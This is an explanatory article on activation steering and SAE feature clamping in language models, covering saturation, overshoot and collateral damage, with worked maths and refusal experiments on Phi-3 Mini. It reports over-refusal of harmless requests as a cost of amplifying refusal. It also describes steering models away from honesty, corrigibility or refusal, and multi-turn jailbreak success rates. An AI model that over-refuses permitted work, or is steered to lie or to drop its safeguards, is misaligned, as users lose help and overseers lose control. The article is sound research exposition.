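# Collateral damage from amplifying a behavior a model already shows

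## What it means to amplify a behavior inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers shape its behavior mainly by training it and giving it written instructions. They can also use activation steering, which leaves the trained model unchanged but pushes the numbers it computes while writing toward a trait they want more of, such as honesty or the refusal of dangerous requests. The method takes little compute, and developers can adjust how hard they push.

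Amplifying a trait causes trouble when the model already shows it. An honest model has little honesty left to gain, but amplifying honesty still changes numbers inside the model that the rest of its behavior depends on. The side effects may include needless refusals, repetitive text, wrong answers, or unintended changes in other traits. How bad the trade-off is depends on how amplification changes the model's computation and on what it means for a model to "already" show a trait, which is not simple to define.

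### Activations and steering vectors

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the current token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the current token's list. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an *activation*, or hidden state. An activation in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, has 1,600 numbers.

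One can picture an activation as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models represent high-level concepts as directions in this space. If refusal has a direction, moving the activation along it should make the model more likely to refuse.

To find such a direction, researchers run the model on two sets of texts, one that shows the behavior and one that shows its opposite, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They average each set and subtract:

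v = μ₊ − μ₋

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as grammar and format, mostly cancels out. What remains is the *steering vector*, v. While the model writes, they add it to the activation h at that layer:

h → h + αv

The number α is the *strength*. A value of zero changes nothing, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behavior. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) illustrates the method with code safety. There, μ₊ is the average activation on safe prompts, μ₋ is the average on malicious ones, and adding v to a new prompt's activations should shift the answer toward safety.

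The simplest version needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the resulting vector to its activations as it continued the sentence "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love. They called the method activation addition. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of continuations with wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

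Later the same year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used directions to read a model as well as to steer it. They instructed a model to be honest or dishonest and extracted a direction that separated the two conditions. They mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the axis of greatest variation, where others take a difference of averages. The direction distinguished held-out honest runs from dishonest ones more than 90% of the time. Adding it made the model tell the truth even when prompted to lie, and subtracting it made an honest model lie.

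In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final letter, A or B. One letter picks the answer that shows the behavior, and the other picks its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at that letter, and they add it at every token after the user's prompt. This method has become the usual baseline for later work.

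How well a steering vector works depends on which activations it is built from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied only where the activations were read and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. Vectors built from activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, steered successfully 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors built from activations averaged over answers that visibly displayed the behavior. A good steering vector seems to capture the state of a model that is about to show a behavior more than the state of one that has just shown it.

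A steering vector also serves as a ruler. Put the average activation without the behavior at 0 and the average activation with it at 1. The *projection* of an activation is its position on this scale:

p = (h − μ₋) · v / ‖v‖²

Adding αv raises p by exactly α, whatever p was before. With a strength of 1, an activation at p = 0 moves to p = 1, the typical level for text that shows the behavior. An activation that starts at p = 1 moves to p = 2, twice as far along the scale as the typical example. This arithmetic comes from the analysis in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024), which describes the fixed shift as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition because it ignores how much of the behavior a given context already elicits. The paper also points out that an activation of all zeros does not mean the behavior is absent, because the typical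 level of most behaviors in a network is not zero. The scale therefore needs a reference point such as μ₋.

The projection is only an estimate of the behavior. Zou and colleagues compared several ways to find a direction that represents how desirable a situation is. The direction that classified examples most accurately had almost no effect on the model's output when they pushed the model's activations along it.

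### Features and clamping

Subtraction requires someone to name the behavior in advance. An alternative is to train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature stands for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstruction was far from perfect, accounting for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

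With a dictionary of features, one can steer a model by *clamping*, which fixes one feature at a chosen value regardless of its natural value and lets the model continue from the altered activation. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times the highest value they had observed, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also clamped a feature that responds to errors in computer code. Sensitivity to mistakes is normally useful, but at three times the feature's maximum, the model produced an error message for code with no bug in it.

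Clamping and adding can have different effects when the model already shows the behavior. Clamping a feature to a value it already has changes nothing, while adding to it still moves the activation. In practice the difference can disappear, because experimenters often choose values several times higher than any the feature reaches naturally.

The same strength can also affect different features very differently. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, in which the same boost pushed some SAE features so hard that the model wrote gibberish, and left others too weak. A developer who knows what a strength of 2 does for one feature or vector therefore knows little about what it will do for another.

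Classifier-free guidance (CFG) amplifies at the output instead of inside the model. It computes the model's output with and without a condition, such as a prompt, then extrapolates from the output without the condition to a point beyond the output with it.

### What "already" can mean

The *baseline level* of a behavior is how strongly the unsteered model shows it. One can measure it as an average over many prompts, on a single prompt, or at a single token, and the results can differ.

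Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Its average refusal rate is 95% on a test set of harmful requests, 50% on an even mixture, and 5.9% in a service where one request in a hundred is harmful. Out of 10,000 requests to this service, the model answers 5 harmful ones that it should refuse and correctly answers 9,405 harmless ones. More refusal can therefore fix at most 5 answers and can spoil up to 9,405. Someone who saw only the 5.9% average might miss this and conclude that the model should refuse more.

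These averages don show how the behavior varies from prompt to prompt. The model's 95% refusal rate could mean that it refuses each harmful prompt 19 times out of 20, or that it always refuses 95 prompts in a hundred and never refuses the other five. In the second case, a push toward refusal can raise the rate only on those five. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), which examines how often a model answers from the context it is given, reports something closer to this uneven pattern. At a strength of 20, steering helped 10.2% of the test items and hurt none, so the score did not change on roughly nine items in ten.

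In two examples from Marshall and colleagues, unsteered Llama 3 8B refused to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and readily gave advice about a career change. With the refusal vector added at strength 1, the model still refused the botnet request, so the vector gained nothing there, but it also wrongly refused to give the career advice, explaining that it could not give guidance on illegal activities.

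The level of a behavior also varies from token to token within one answer. Once a model has written "I can't help with that", pushing it further toward refusal at each later token can probably add only emphasis or repetition. Zou and colleagues gave a model a story in which it was a student with a D−, whose teacher had lost the gradebook and was asking the class to report their own grades. The model honestly reported the D−, but it had been almost as likely to claim a C. At the token for the letter, D had a probability of 39.8% and C had 37.3%. Pushing toward honesty at that token might do some good that it could not do at the words on either side.

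### Saturation, overshoot and collateral damage

*Saturation* is the point past which more strength yields almost no more of the behavior. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, encountered it while considering whether to test corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. Steering made their three models only slightly more corrigible, but it worked strongly in the opposite direction. They attribute the difference to the models' already high corrigibility, and in their experiments they steered the models away from it.

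Panickssery and colleagues' results for Llama 2 13B Chat show the same flattening for refusal. With no special instructions, the model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78, and steering raised it to 0.86. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for refusal, the probability was 0.95 before steering and 0.92 after. The test had 50 questions, so the small drop may be noise, but there was no gain. Steering can still strengthen some behaviors that start at a high level. With a system prompt that favored short-term rewards, it raised the probability of the short-term answer from 0.81 to 0.94.

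A missing gain can have other causes. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, the model scored 0.555 when prompted to rely on the context and 0.606 when steering was added to the prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant on 137 items. Further training raised the score to 0.759 on the same items, so the behavior had plenty of room to grow. The steering vector may have been weak, or the test too small to detect its effect.

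*Overshoot* is amplifying a behavior past the point where any further increase does more harm than good. It can begin well before saturation if the harm grows quickly. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from personality traits to punctuation habits, at strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the trait typically rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Because these losses begin before the peak, the best strength can be lower than the one that brings out the most of the trait. Taimeskhanov and colleagues find in a mathematical analysis that the location of such peaks changes with the context, which is a reason to doubt that any single strength suits every prompt.

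*Collateral damage* is the harm that amplifying a behavior causes alongside any improvement. It comes in three kinds, and a test for one can easily miss the others.

One kind of collateral damage is an excess of the trait itself, where the model shows the amplified behavior in places nobody wanted it. The refused career advice and the invented error message are both examples.

Amplifying a behavior can also reduce a model's general capability. The model may produce incoherent or repetitive text, give wrong answers, or fail at tasks unrelated to the trait. In Bas and Novak's trials, the average relevance score under steering was 44 out of 100, compared with 79 and 82 for two models controlled with prompts alone. That average includes strengths that no careful developer would use, and milder steering can look harmless. Panickssery and colleagues found no significant effect on a broad multiple-choice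 exam of general knowledge, although larger multipliers visibly worsened the model's open-ended writing. Models that act as agents can fail abruptly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes an agent that, without steering, made no tool calls (requests to outside programs such as a web search) in 38% of test scenarios. In one of the steered conditions, it made no tool calls in any scenario at strengths above 5.

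The remaining kind is change in unrelated behaviors. Steering vectors for different traits overlap, so a push along one is partly a push along others. In Llama 3.2 3B, Anderson and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.80 between the vector for cooperating with other AI systems and the vector for seeking power, so a push of length 1 along the cooperation vector also moves 0.80 along the power-seeking one. This overlap does not prove that the model's answers about power will change, but a developer who scores only cooperation would miss the change if it happened.

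## Why the gain shrinks while the cost remains

Amplifying a behavior that a model already shows can increase it only a little, but it still changes the probability of everything else the model might write. Two mathematical analyses describe how the gain and the collateral damage vary with the strength of the amplification. Both make simplifying assumptions, some of which matter a great deal when the model already shows the behavior.

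### How the gain flattens

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total to get probabilities, an operation called the softmax. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds by e. This raises a probability of 25% to 48%, but raises a probability of 99.5% to only 99.8%.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, build a theory of steering on this arithmetic. They score a behavior by taking the probability of a good answer and subtracting the probability of a bad one. The score B runs from −1, where every answer is bad, to +1, where every answer is good. If the unsteered score is B₀, then at strength α the score is at least

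B(α) ≥ tanh(Δλα + arctanh(B₀))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that is almost straight around zero and flattens out toward −1 and +1. Because arctanh is its inverse, the right-hand side equals B₀ at zero strength. The constant λ is the distance that one unit of strength moves the final activation, from which the model computes the logits. Δ measures how well that movement separates good answers from bad ones.

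The proof needs two assumptions. The final activation must move in proportion to the strength, and the movement must raise the logit of every good answer relative to every bad one, by a margin of at least Δ per unit of distance. Each unit of strength then multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least a fixed factor, and tanh converts the odds back into a score. (The theorem omits a factor of one half that appears at the end of its own proof. This rescales the strength but leaves the shape of the curve alone.)

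Take a push with Δλα = 0.5, which multiplies the odds of a good answer by e, and apply it to three models that start from different scores:

| Starting score | Score after the push | Gain in score | Good answers before | Good answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.962 | 0.06 | 95% | 98.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The slope of the curve at a score of B is 1 − B², which is 0.75 at −0.5, 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99.

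Gains near the top are small because the scale ends at 1. A model at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 by any method, and a model at 0.99 can gain at most 0.01. The formula cannot prove this because it gives only a minimum. The theorem describes how a model approaches the top.

The curve is also flat at the bottom, where a model that starts at −0.99 gains only about 0.017 from the same push. But there the developer can get a larger gain by pushing harder. At five times the strength, that model's score rises by 0.84 under the formula, while a model that starts at 0.99 still gains just under 0.01.

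### How the cost grows

Wolf and colleagues measure the loss of helpfulness with questions unrelated to the steered behavior, such as asking a model steered toward harmlessness about international law. They define helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer. They assume that steering shifts the logits of the most likely tokens at random, with no tendency to favor right answers over wrong ones.

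Random shifts in the logits cancel out only to a first approximation, because exponentiation makes the increases larger than the decreases. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and two wrong answers 20% each. A push raises the logit of one wrong answer by 0.5 relative to the right answer and lowers the other by 0.5. The weight of the first grows by 65% and the weight of the second falls by 39%, so their combined weight rises and the probability of the right answer drops to 57.1%. Doubling the shifts lowers it to 49.3%, which increases the loss from 2.9 points to 10.7, or nearly four times.

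The general result has the same form. If P₀ is the probability of the right answer without steering, then

P(α) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · k · (1 + cα²)]

The constant c depends on how much random movement each unit of strength adds to the logits, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how loose the bound is. For small strengths, the bound falls with the square of α.

B₀ does not appear in this formula, so a push toward harmlessness affects the law question in the same way whether or not the model was already harmless. In the example above, values within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their data make cα² about 0.03. If the bound were tight, a model that started at 60% on unrelated questions would fall to 59.3%. That loss of 0.7 points is the same in every row of the table, while the share of good answers rises by 22 points in the first row, 3.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. A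 developer may well value one safe answer more than one correct answer about law, but in the third row that preference is the only reason to steer.

Small losses also compound over long answers. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing the right token at each step, it gets a 100-token answer entirely right 37% of the time. At 98.5% per step, this falls to 22%. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to longer answers by applying it at every token, and the leading term is still quadratic.

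Because the gain starts out linear and the cost quadratic, doubling a small strength doubles the gain and quadruples the cost. Wolf and colleagues conclude that steering is worthwhile within a range of small strengths. This range narrows as the starting score nears its ceiling. If the gain is roughly Δλα(1 − B₀²) and the cost is a constant times α², the best strength is proportional to 1 − B₀². Moving from a starting score of 0.9 to one of 0.99 cuts the best strength to about a tenth and the net benefit to about a ninetieth. Under this theory, a weak enough push can still help a nearly perfect model, but a developer who reuses a setting from a weaker model will probably overshoot.

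### The tests on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested both bounds on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the base version, which had only learned to predict text, toward refusing harmful instructions and disagreeing with racist statements. The chat version already did both, and they steered it the other way. They built each vector from 128 pairs of texts and measured behavior on 100 instructions or statements.

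In every case the score followed an S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change its sign. On multiple-choice questions about law, genetics and computer science, the probability the models gave the right answer was highest near zero strength. It fell roughly like a parabola on both sides, but had not fallen far at 2.5. Scores on a programming test also peaked near zero strength. The researchers also ran the same experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

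These results support the general shape of both curves, but Wolf and colleagues didn't test the case that matters most here, which is pushing an already aligned model further toward alignment. They steered the base model toward alignment when it still had most of the possible gain ahead of it, and they steered the aligned chat model away from alignment.

The smooth curve for harmful instructions has a second possible explanation. The models in that test always chose the most likely token, so the response to each instruction flipped at a particular strength. Wolf and colleagues point out that the average looks gradual because different instructions flip at different strengths. Such a curve reflects the spread of these thresholds at least as much as a gradual change on any one prompt. Near the top of the curve, almost every response has already flipped, so more strength changes only the few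 that remain.

Wolf and colleagues found stronger evidence that the shifts they treat as random look random than that steering separates good answers from bad ones. Across the ten most likely tokens, the random shifts roughly followed a bell curve whose width grew in proportion to steering strength. The theorem requires every good answer to gain on every bad one, but they measured only the distance between the average good token and the average bad token. From this they estimated Δλ at 0.1 to 0.4, whereas fitting the curves to the behavior required values from 0.5 to 3. They attribute the gap to their direct estimate covering the whole range of strengths, while most of the change in behavior happens in a narrower range. They also prove a version of the theorem that tolerates some misplaced answers, but its guarantee holds only up to a maximum strength.

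### Why single words rise and then fall

All good answers get the same behavior score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues find changes to individual tokens that continue after the score has flattened.

They work with a much simpler model than a real transformer. Its vocabulary divides into concepts that share no tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. It has no stack of layers. Training assigns each context a vector of numbers directly, and a single matrix converts that vector into logits. They also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities match those in its training data exactly. With the steering vector defined as a difference of averages, the probability of a token z at strength α is proportional to

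p₀(z) · exp(αM(z))

where p₀(z) is its unsteered probability. M(z) is the token's log-odds, which compares how likely the token is after contexts that show the concept with how likely it is after the contexts on the other side of the subtraction. Tokens that belong to the concept have positive log-odds, and all others have log-odds of zero or below.

Under this formula, a token's probability rises as long as its log-odds are above the current probability-weighted average. Steering shifts probability toward tokens with high log-odds, which raises that average until it exceeds the log-odds of all but the highest-scoring tokens. The probability of most tokens therefore rises, peaks and then falls, and it peaks earlier for tokens outside the concept than for tokens inside it.

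A made-up case with three words shows the pattern. A developer steers toward joy, and the log-odds are 0 for "table", 1 for "cheerful" and 2 for "ecstatic":

| Strength | "table" | "cheerful" | "ecstatic" | Joyful words in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 45% | 33% | 22% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| 3 | 3% | 16% | 81% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 6.8% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

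"Cheerful" peaks at 34%, at a strength of about 1.35, and then falls even though it is a joyful word. The total share of joyful words, F, keeps rising along an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). The curve's slope contains the factor F(1 − F), so it approaches zero as F approaches 1. Wolf and colleagues derive the same flattening in different units. The agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be, because the flattening comes from the softmax in both analyses.

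Suppose a model's unsteered probabilities already look like the row for strength 3. Because steering multiplies probabilities, one more unit takes this model to the last row. The share of joyful words rises by 2.5 points, while "ecstatic" gains 12 points, mostly from "cheerful". Steering still changes the output a lot, but mostly by reducing variety. This may be one reason why strongly steered models repeat themselves.

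### What the push costs in prediction

For the cost, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text. The less probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher its cross-entropy. For small strengths, they prove that the increase is approximately

½ · Var(M) · α²

Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds among the tokens the model might choose, averaged over all contexts. If all plausible next tokens had the same log-odds, steering would multiply their probabilities by the same factor and leave the prediction unchanged. The more the log-odds differ, the more steering distorts the prediction.

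The cost can also fall near the ceiling. Part of the variance comes from the difference between tokens inside the concept and tokens outside it, and this part fades once nearly all the probability is inside. In the three-word example, a model that starts from the row for strength 3 instead of strength 0 has less than a quarter of the slope in joyful words but three quarters of the variance. The cost on that prompt has therefore fallen a little, while the gain has fallen much more. On unrelated text, the cost may not fall at all.

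Neither formula covers very large strengths. Real transformers repeatedly normalize activations, rescaling them to a standard size. As α grows, the added vector αv outweighs the original activation and everything later layers add. After rescaling, the activation points along v, whatever the prompt was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in this limit the next-token probabilities depend only on the steering vector. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for a joy vector included "happiness" and "laughter", and those for a medical vector included "clinical" and "patients". Cross-entropy then levels off because the prompt no longer influences the prediction.

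This result also limits the theorem about good answers. Wolf and colleagues conclude that strong enough amplification guarantees an aligned answer to any prompt, because the final activation keeps moving in the right direction. Normalization caps that movement. Their paper assumes proportional movement only for small strengths, so the curve may hold at the strengths developers would use, but the guarantee at extreme strengths does not follow for a real transformer. A model pushed that far might still count as perfectly safe, for instance because it starts every reply with a refusal.

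### The evidence from other models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

The rise and fall of single tokens appeared across the models, most clearly with steering in middle or late layers. In early layers, the tokens that came to dominate often had nothing to do with the concept. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was lowest near zero steering strength, rose on both sides and leveled off at large strengths. Accuracy on a general-knowledge exam also fell as the strength of the evil vector increased.

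The predicted sigmoid held less reliably. The researchers report that it appeared more often than not, with messier curves for lying than for joy. Some curves dipped before rising again. For the evil vector in a small Gemma model, they traced an early bump to the language model that judged the outputs, which had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge more precise instructions removed most of the bump.

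von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, had already reported similar trends in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters, steered toward truthfulness, humor, creativity and other qualities. They tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, and found that its logarithm grew with the square of strength. If some push raises perplexity by 10%, a push twice as strong then raises it by 46%, and one three times as strong by 136%.

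Their evidence that the gain flattens is weaker. In an example from Llama 2, the effect grew linearly while perplexity stayed below 100, and beyond that the measurements became noisy. They assumed the tanh curve, reasoning that a concept can't be present more than all the time. The quadratic fit covers perplexities up to 2,000, far outside normal use. When they listed their best settings, they considered only strengths that kept perplexity below 10. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis suggests that the quadratic law should hold only when the strength is near zero.

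A larger experiment appears to contradict the sigmoid. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. Successful answers became more common as steering strength increased, then less common. Bas and Novak found a similar peak in tests of 50 behaviors.

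The difference comes largely from the scoring. Fan and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it showed the concept and responded coherently to the prompt. The judge in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. It would pass an answer like "happiness happiness happiness", which Fan and colleagues would count as a failure. The concept score can therefore stay at its maximum while useful answers that contain the concept become rare, and a developer who tracks only that score will miss the decline.

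Fan and colleagues also found that some concepts went from too little steering to too much within a small range of strengths, while others left a wide margin. Their data have a gap near the ceiling, however, because they excluded every pair of prompt and concept where the unsteered model already succeeded, such as a request to summarize an academic paper paired with a formal, academic tone. The exclusion made sense for studying when steering causes success, but it removed the cases in which steering could only leave a good answer alone or spoil it.

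*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of openly available models, includes traits that start high. It labels a trait "natural" if a judge rates its unsteered expression at 70 or more out of 100 and steering at a strength of 2.5 adds no more than 10 points. A trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points before reaching the top of the scale, but one that starts at 70 has 30 points of apparent room, so the scale's ceiling cannot explain a gain of 10 or less. The label does not test the theory, though, because its definition excludes any trait with a high start and a large gain.

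### How far the argument reaches near the ceiling

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from their formula for cross-entropy that steering necessarily harms a model's overall performance. This conclusion assumes perfect training. Without that assumption, cross-entropy also has a linear term, whose slope is the average log-odds of the tokens the model would choose minus the average log-odds of the tokens in the real text. Perfect training makes the two averages equal, so the term disappears.

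Real models do not fit every task perfectly. Suppose a model's average is 0.30 on some task, the average in the correct answers is 0.40, and the variance is 0.31. Steering then improves predictions up to a strength of about 0.65, with the best result at about half that, and harms them beyond it. Small pushes can therefore help on particular tasks, and some experiments have found such improvements. The tests on web text could easily miss them, because making a model more evil or more joyful is unlikely to help it predict ordinary web pages. The assumption of a perfect fit is also less plausible for chat models, because developers deliberately train them away from the text they first learned to predict.

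The linear term can also make matters worse when a model already shows more of the behavior than the task calls for. The slope is then positive, so even the smallest push toward the behavior hurts prediction in proportion to its strength. A small first push helps only if the model shows too little of the behavior for the task, and a high level doesn't by itself mean the model shows too much. A model that refuses nearly every request for help with a cyberattack may be refusing as often as it should, while a model that refuses one medical question in five is probably refusing too often already.

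Wolf and colleagues' bound on helpfulness also allows steering to improve accuracy. In their results, the constant k is at most 0.5. At that value, the bound without steering is 75% for a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time, so a small push could raise accuracy by several points without contradicting the theorem. For a question it answers correctly 95% of the time, the bound starts at 97.4%, which leaves little room for improvement. The theorem therefore constrains small pushes only on questions the model already answers well.

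With four possible answers, the bound also fails by chance half the time. In a quarter of cases, the random shifts favor the right answer over all three wrong ones, and steering makes the model more accurate. In another quarter, they favor all three wrong answers over the right one. These cases partly offset each other over many questions, and average accuracy falls toward 25%, the result of guessing, as strength grows.

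An important gain can barely change the score. In the first worked example, the model that started at 0.99 gained only 0.006, but over a million answers, bad ones fall from 5,000 to about 1,850. The odds improve by the same factor at every starting point, and the harm that remains when the score is near its ceiling may not be small. A developer worried about rare but disastrous answers may therefore still have good reason to amplify the behavior.

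The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so the gain also depends on how unevenly the behavior is spread across prompts. If every prompt scores 0.9, the example push raises the average by 0.06. If fourteen prompts in fifteen score almost 1 and the fifteenth scores −0.5, the average is still 0.9, but the push raises it by only 0.03, and nearly all of that gain comes from the fifteenth prompt. The push barely changes the scores on the other fourteen but still causes side effects there.

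The most serious omission is requests that resemble the ones a developer wants to affect. The quadratic cost applies to questions unrelated to the behavior, where the shifts are random. A harmless question about household chemicals is related to refusal, so a refusal vector may well systematically raise the chance that the model refuses it. The cost then follows the same S-shaped curve as the gain, and it can start on a steeper part.

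The model in the earlier example refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If a push multiplies the odds of refusal by e for both, the refusal rate rises from 95% to 98.1% on harmful requests and from 5% to 12.5% on harmless ones. The push therefore adds 3.1 points of wanted refusals and 7.5 points of unwanted ones, before counting any damage to the model's general ability. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real refusal vector affects harmless requests.

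## What happens when refusal is amplified

Refusal is convenient for testing over-amplification because most chat models have already learned it in safety training, and because researchers have built test sets of requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) used such test sets to measure the effects of amplifying a single SAE feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had gone through extensive safety training.

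The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer. When they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, it refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. To find out which features affected refusal, they clamped each one to 12 in turn and gave the model 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a test set of safe and unsafe requests often framed as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. Most of the 52 features made little difference or lowered the refusal rate. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 97%, and they used it for their main experiments, with clamps at 10 and 12.

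### One clamp, two test sets

The second test set, XSTest, has 200 plainly unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. To measure general ability, the researchers used MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). They also tried a system prompt that told the model to behave responsibly and resist attempts to bypass its safety instructions.

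| Phi-3 Mini | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.33% | 69.50% | 90.65% | 96.02% |
| Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | 90.50% | 96.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.03% | 18.10% | 40.63% | 68.36% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.60% | 55.20% | 36.40% | 45.60% |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 68.80% | 68.00% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
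| Accuracy, TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 67.20% | 60.11% | 53.82% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 82.50% | 83.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% |

The clamp at 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 38 points on Wild Guard, where the model had often failed to refuse. On XSTest, where it already refused nine prompts in ten, the same clamp added 3.5 points, or seven more refusals out of 200, which could be chance. The clamp also cut accuracy by 33 points on MMLU and by 47 on GSM8K. A developer whose users send requests like those in XSTest would lose that much accuracy for almost no increase in refusals.

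The ceiling at 100% explains only part of the contrast. The clamp eliminated about 90% of the failures to refuse on Wild Guard, but only 37% on XSTest. It multiplied the odds of refusing an unsafe prompt by 17 on Wild Guard and by 1.6 on XSTest, where a factor of 17 would have raised the refusal rate to 99.4%. Phi-3 Mini may not treat the unsafe XSTest prompts it still answered as dangerous. The comparison also favors Wild Guard, because O'Brien and colleagues had picked the feature for its effect on a sample of that test set. They also used a different model to judge each set.

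Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rose sharply. On XSTest, the clamp at 12 produced 60 additional refusals of safe prompts alongside the seven additional refusals of unsafe ones. On both test sets, it multiplied the odds of refusal by about twice as much for safe prompts as for unsafe ones. Clamping feature 22373 was therefore less selective for unsafe prompts than raising the odds of refusal by the same factor for every prompt would have been.

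The system prompt also made the model refuse more than half of the safe XSTest prompts, a higher share than with the clamp at 12, but it barely changed accuracy. In this experiment, both methods made the model refuse more harmless requests, but only clamping its activations made it worse at exams and arithmetic. The system prompt also did slightly better against attackers who worked toward a harmful request over several turns, cutting their average success rate from 56% to 29%, compared with 33% for the clamp at 12.

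### Wrong answers without refusals

The steered model scored lower on the exams because it answered questions incorrectly. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether it had refused any questions in the three benchmarks and found no refusals. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers are spread about evenly over the four letters. In one math problem, it gave 270 as the number of empty apartments in a building with only 120 apartments.

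The losses were not concentrated in subjects that might provoke a refusal. Accuracy fell from 89% to 41% in marketing and from 81% to 27% in world history, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In college mathematics it fell only from 35% to 30%, probably because it was already low.

The SAE's imperfect reconstruction of activations can explain very little of the damage. When the researchers ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions without clamping anything, MMLU fell by 2.3 points to 66.46%, while GSM8K rose to 85.67% and TruthfulQA to 66.25%.

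They also amplified a philosophy feature found in the same Molotov cocktail refusal. The model brought philosophers into unrelated answers and said Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its benchmark scores also fell, sometimes further than with the refusal feature. This suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from pushing the activations so far and has little to do with refusal itself, although one other feature is a small sample. The result also agrees with Wolf and colleagues' theory, in which the drop in performance on unrelated questions does not depend on how much of the behavior the model already shows.

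### What a clamp adds

How far a clamp moves an activation depends on the feature's natural value. O'Brien and colleagues added the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct back in after clamping, so everything except the chosen feature stayed as it was. The clamp then amounts to

h → h + (c − z)w

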